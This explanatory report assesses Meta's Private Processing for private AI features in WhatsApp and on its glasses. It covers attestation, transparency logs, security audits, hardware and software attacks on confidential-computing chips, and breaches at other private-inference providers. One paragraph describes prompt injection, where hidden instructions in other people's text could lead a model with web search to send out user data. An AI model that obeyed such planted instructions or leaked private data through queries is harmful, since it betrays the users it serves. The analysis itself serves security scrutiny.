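The owner of a log submits only an entry number and a 32-byte hash to Cloudflare, according to Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* documentation. Cloudflare checks that the number is one higher than the last and that the hash has not appeared before. It then adds the time and signs the entry. Anyone can query the public logs.

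The ban on repeated hashes stops Meta from renewing an expired image by resubmitting its hash. But Cloudflare doesn't receive the software, so Cloudflare's signature shows only that Meta registered a particular hash at a given time.

In a footnote, Meta describes the record as "a simple log maintained by a third party" and says it does not use a Merkle tree, a hash tree like the one that protects Azure's disk images. With a Merkle tree, someone who has saved an old root hash can get a short proof that the current log still contains every earlier entry. With Meta's log, researchers have to keep their own copies, or trust Cloudflare not to remove entries or show different people different versions. Two signed entries with the same number would reveal conflicting versions, but only if someone compared them. Cloudflare already audits a tree-based log for WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys,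 so both companies have experience with the stronger method.

Meta promises to give "eligible researchers", a term it does not define, the binaries that match the logged hashes, and lets them run the binaries in an environment close to the real one. It can delay sharing a binary that contains a confidential security fix, typically for up to 90 days. A base system valid for only a few weeks could therefore expire before researchers see it.

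Model weights and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) stay private, but their hashes are in the log, so Meta cannot give one user a special prompt without creating an entry. Researchers cannot work out a prompt's instructions from its hash. A bad prompt could produce a misleading summary, but neither prompts nor weights can open a network connection. However, a model with permission to search the web can send information out of the protected machine.

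### Incognito Chat and web searches

Web search matters most for Incognito Chat, the private chatbot Meta announced on 13 May 2026. Meta does not save the conversations, and messages disappear by default, according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. Good Morning America reported that users can send and receive only text and must confirm their age. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that the chatbot refuses harmful requests and can eventually stop responding to a user.

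PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, points out that Meta's advertising systems cannot use these conversations if the protection works. Meta has said it will use ordinary conversations with its AI to personalise adverts.

When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query from the prompt and the relevant conversation. The query leaves the protected machine in plaintext and passes through Meta's infrastructure to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters can leave the machine per prompt. Meta does not attach the user's identity to a query, but the query itself may contain it. A query with a person's full name, town and illness could identify the user, unlike a general one such as "side effects of stopping sertraline". Users can see the exact queries and can switch web search off.

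Text from other people also creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. Meta dismisses this risk in its list of threats, saying that features using Private Processing share no data with anyone else. This contradicts its section on web search, where it gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries. The risk would be greatest for a feature that can both read other people's messages and search the web. Meta plans a feature called Side Chat that will read an existing conversation to help the user with it, but has not said whether Side Chat will search the web.

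### The in-app transparency report

WhatsApp can produce a report of a user's requests to Private Processing. The feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, the phone creates reports when asked, and the user decides where to save them.

One part of the report lists the type and time of each request, the messages sent, the name of the conversation and the answer. Ana could use it to check that the app had sent only the family group's messages. The record is incomplete because WhatsApp redacts messages that are no longer available and leaves out messages from locked chats.

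The other part contains technical evidence, including the machines' attestation reports, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signatures with their times and entry numbers. Few users could interpret it, but a security researcher could check the signatures, look up the hashes in the public log and examine the matching binaries. Researchers could also compare reports from several people to see whether one of them had received different software. Ana would need to remove her messages before sharing her report. The report would also be incomplete if a malicious version of the app sent additional data without recording it.

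### Storing memories from AI glasses

WhatsApp's version of Private Processing avoids storing messages, but Meta's AI glasses need storage because some planned features recall earlier conversations or moments. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Meta intends to provide it. The protected machine encrypts the data with a key supplied by the user before sending it to storage. When the user later asks about a past event, the device checks a protected machine and gives it the key. The machine then decrypts the data and searches it internally, because an outside database could reveal a pattern in which records the user looked up, even if it held only encrypted data.

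The glasses also fetch their anonymous tokens at random times. If they fetched a token just before each request, Meta might connect the two by their timing. Pogorelec describes the software log for the glasses as "publicly witnessed". In transparency logs, this usually means that independent parties sign the log's current state, which makes it harder to show different versions to different people. Meta doesn't describe WhatsApp's log as having this feature.

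According to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), Meta was still preparing the option for the glasses on 25 September 2026, along with one for Muse, its personal agent. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, told Fried that confidential processing does not solve the problem of putting cameras and microphones into everyday devices. Passers-by whom the glasses record have no say in whether the wearer chooses to use Private Processing.

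## What have audits, attacks and critics shown?

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before it launched in 2025. Both found flaws that could have let an insider or intruder get around its protections, and Meta fixed most of them. Since then, researchers have broken the processor features that Private Processing, Azure and Google Cloud all rely on.

### The two audits of Private Processing

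Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they assumed an attacker inside Meta who could touch the servers. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, sort the 28 issues they found by severity:

| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | All issues |
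|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

Meta explained why it left the eight lesser issues unfixed. The team found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025, mostly reading source code. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings. Meta fixed 16 of them, accepted the risk of four and postponed one. The five that remained were low risk at most.

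Meta paid for both audits, and each was limited in time and scope. Neither firm examined the systems that Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and NVIDIA run or supply, and Trail of Bits did not try to tamper with the hardware. Both reviewed the message summary feature while Meta was still writing the code, so their results do not cover Incognito Chat or web search. At the time, the model machines did not verify the GPU's attestation. Trail of Bits recommended another review once Meta finished building that check.

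### Flaws in the attestation

Attestation works only if the measurement covers everything that can change how the machine behaves. Trail of Bits found two gaps in Meta's measurement. In one, the machine loaded a settings file after the hardware had measured the software, so an insider could have added a setting that loaded extra code at start-up. That code could have copied every message to another server, and the phone would still have accepted the machine because the measurement would not have changed. Meta now allows only safe characters in these settings and blocks dangerous settings by name.

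The other gap involved the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to add a fake device, and the operating system would have given that device access to protected memory, including the messages and keys stored there. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables, and any change to them now alters the measurement.

Two more flaws were in the phone's checks. In one, the phone read the firmware version from the attestation report, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could have made the report show a newer version. The app now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD, which an attacker cannot forge by compromising the firmware.

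The reports also contained no random number (nonce) from the phone's current connection. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its report and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere and shown the same report to every phone that connected. Meta fixed this by adding a nonce from the current connection to each report.

One of NCC Group's most notable findings was that Meta itself served users their OHTTP keys, so it could have singled out a user by sending them a special key. Phones now get the keys from Fastly. NCC also found that the hypervisor could attach extra network cards to a CVM, which could have let private data out. Both firms noticed that entries in the software log never expired, so an attacker could have kept using an old image with known flaws. Meta fixed these problems too.

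Bakos Lang and colleagues write that fully verifiable transparency would require every file and program to be open source and covered by attestation. They also call for reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get a file with the same hash as the released one. Meta's images do not meet this standard, so researchers have to work out what a program does from its binary. Hess and colleagues suggest that Meta commit to a maximum delay before releasing each image. If an undisclosed security fix prevents a prompt release, they want an independent reviewer to examine the change and publish the result.

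SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, the type of connection that Private Processing uses between the phone and the server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection. In all seven, an attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert its data to a compromised one. The article lists Private Processing among the affected systems. The design in Meta's October 2026 white paper still relies on a check of this general kind.

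### Attacks with physical access

Several research teams have attacked the link between a server's processor and its memory. BadRAM, from 2024, altered the data that a memory module uses to report its size, so the processor detected twice as much memory as there was. Two addresses then pointed to the same memory location, and an attacker could use one to bypass the protection on the other. AMD's firmware now checks for such duplicates at startup and records the result in the attestation report (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Battering RAM avoided that check by creating the duplicates after startup (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). It used a cheap interposer for DDR4, an older type of memory.

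The TEE.fail attack followed in October 2025 and worked on DDR5, the newer type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, a device that sits between one memory module and its slot, for less than $1,000. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the host's operating system kernel. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed for the attack at three minutes.

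The interposer sees only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without being able to read it. By matching values this way, the team recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus.

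The team got past NVIDIA's confidential mode without compromising the GPU. They forged the processor's report with the stolen Intel key and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. An AI program then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. The CVM's software is the only link between the two reports, so forging the processor's report undermines both.

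Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel's earlier technology for PCs had stronger encryption but protected only 512 MB of memory. Intel switched to weaker encryption for the server version, which had to cover up to 1 TB.

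*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a small, low-cost device that discards selected writes to memory. If a CVM replaces a 9 in its memory with a 5 and the device discards that write, the CVM later reads back the 9. The old value decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they were easier to notice because they needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus. The new device runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

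On Intel's TDX, the team used DDRop to switch a CVM into debug mode and forge its attestation reports. The device can also interfere with CVMs on AMD's SEV-SNP. Like TEE.fail, the attack requires control of the server as well as the interposer, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

These attacks affect the technology behind all three companies' services. Azure's GPU machines and Meta's Private Processing use SEV-SNP, and Google's H100 machines use TDX. Locked data centres keep most outsiders away from the memory slots, and a rogue technician would also need administrator access to the host. The company that owns the servers has both physical and administrator access. Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's design protects against this company as the operator of the hypervisor but relies on it not to attack the hardware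 physically.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

A stolen attestation key can do far more damage than a break-in at a single machine. In the earlier example, program B copies messages to another server, and a careful client rejects its measurement, 9e07. But someone who has stolen a chip's key can run B on an ordinary computer and sign a report with the measurement of the honest program A, 4f1c. A careful client would accept this report because the signature is valid, the report can include the client's nonce, and A's hash is in the transparency log. The thief can also copy the key to any number of computers.

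The thief still has to route users' traffic to the fake machine. The operator could do this easily, but an outsider would have to break into the operator's network or divert connections on their way there.

A public list of authorised chips makes most stolen keys useless. Each chip has its own identity, so a client can refuse a report from any chip that is not on the list. An attacker could no longer buy a second-hand processor, extract its key and pass it off as one of Meta's servers. If someone steals a key from a listed chip, the operator can remove that chip without replacing the others. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and several blockchain projects that use TEEs have begun to adopt them.

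NCC Group judged hardware attacks on Private Processing infeasible as long as Meta's log includes its chips' identities, which it now does. This judgment is more convincing about attacks by outsiders than about attacks by Meta, which physically holds every listed chip and could extract a key from one. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta keep records of who has handled each processor and fit the servers with protection that reveals tampering. In the longer term, they want third parties to be able to verify these measures.

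### Attacks through software alone

An intruder who takes over the host remotely cannot install an interposer, but may be able to break SEV-SNP with software alone. *Mior* (2026) describes such an attack. It changes the routing inside the processor so that AMD's security processor sets up memory protection on a device the attacker controls instead of in the real memory. The start-up checks pass even though the protections are missing. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a CVM's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

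*SKYFALL* uses a side channel in AMD's processors. To save time, the processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where in its cache the data is. Different addresses can have the same hash, and privileged software on the host can exploit these collisions to read data it shouldn't have access to. The researchers extracted both decrypted microcode updates and data from SEV-SNP virtual machines this way.

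Chip makers often fix such flaws with new firmware, which clients can then require. Shen and Qin showed that this remedy fails on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Using only software, they extracted the secret from which a Milan chip derives its signing keys for every firmware version. An attacker with that secret can run old, flawed firmware and sign reports that identify it as the newest version, or even as one that AMD has not released yet.

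AMD replied that it did not need to act, because the attack starts with a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD's fix relied on old firmware being unable to sign as new firmware, and Shen and Qin broke that protection. Clients can still refuse Milan chips altogether. AMD's next two generations include an extra check that blocks the first step of the attack.

### Failures at Phala and NEAR AI

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes security failures at two smaller providers of confidential AI in November 2026, neither of which involved breaking the hardware. The security researcher HD Moore had sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. Afterwards OpenRouter, which distributes requests among providers, disconnected three of the providers, apparently including Phala.

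Phala runs all its models in TEEs, which should have protected the prompts. But the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker had also got into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. An open-source developer had previously reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in such a mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, but sent none after 11 November.

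At NEAR AI, the TEE was working, but the code inside it had a flaw. The company serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program. SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights that can turn incoming data into running code, so it is meant to be protected by an administrator's password, but NEAR AI never set one. A bug in the company's own proxy let outside requests reach the administrator functions, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker used this to run malicious code. Users could not have learned of the flaw through attestation, because the vulnerable program was the one NEAR AI had meant to run.

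Reviewers had come close to preventing this attack. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's published images since July. It warned in August that the administrator functions had no password, and warned in September that only the proxy protected them, but it missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy.

Volunteers do most of the auditing of private inference providers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers use, a 2025 review of dstack, the toolkit that both Phala and NEAR AI use. Miller knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in these systems. Venice, a service that resells access to such providers, had a flaw that could let an insider read users' answers by swapping an encryption key. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed it.

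### Comparison with end-to-end encryption

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objects to treating TEEs as a solution for AI in private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which helps provide mathematical guarantees that the messaging company cannot read messages. They acknowledge that nothing can guarantee what happens to a message once it reaches a phone. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone than about AI that needs a company's server.

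*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, makes a similar case against Private Processing. It argues that confidential cloud computing has weak foundations, especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and that people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

The physical attacks support this distinction. With end-to-end encryption, Meta's servers never have the keys to a conversation, so tampering with the servers' memory would not reveal it. With Private Processing, the messages are in plaintext inside a processor and a GPU that Meta owns, so an attack on those chips could expose the messages even if the encryption and Meta's code had no flaws.

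Meta uses servers because phones often lack the computing power. It says it wants any attempt to weaken the protection to either stop the service or become publicly discoverable. Private Processing partly meets the EFF's demands, which include opt-in consent before AI built into a device can access encrypted conversations and an easy way to switch AI off. NCC Group checked the code of the Android and iPhone apps and confirmed that only the user can start a summary.

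The auditors were cautiously positive. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details, and that the flaws it found came from Meta's implementation, not the TEE model. NCC Group warned that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware technologies, which are fairly new and "have imperfect track records".

NCC Group says users must also trust Meta to keep malicious behaviour out of its closed-source components, guard its signing keys and not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. WhatsApp's ordinary encryption already requires users to trust a closed-source Meta app. With Private Processing, they must also trust the server software, the chips and the people who can physically reach them.
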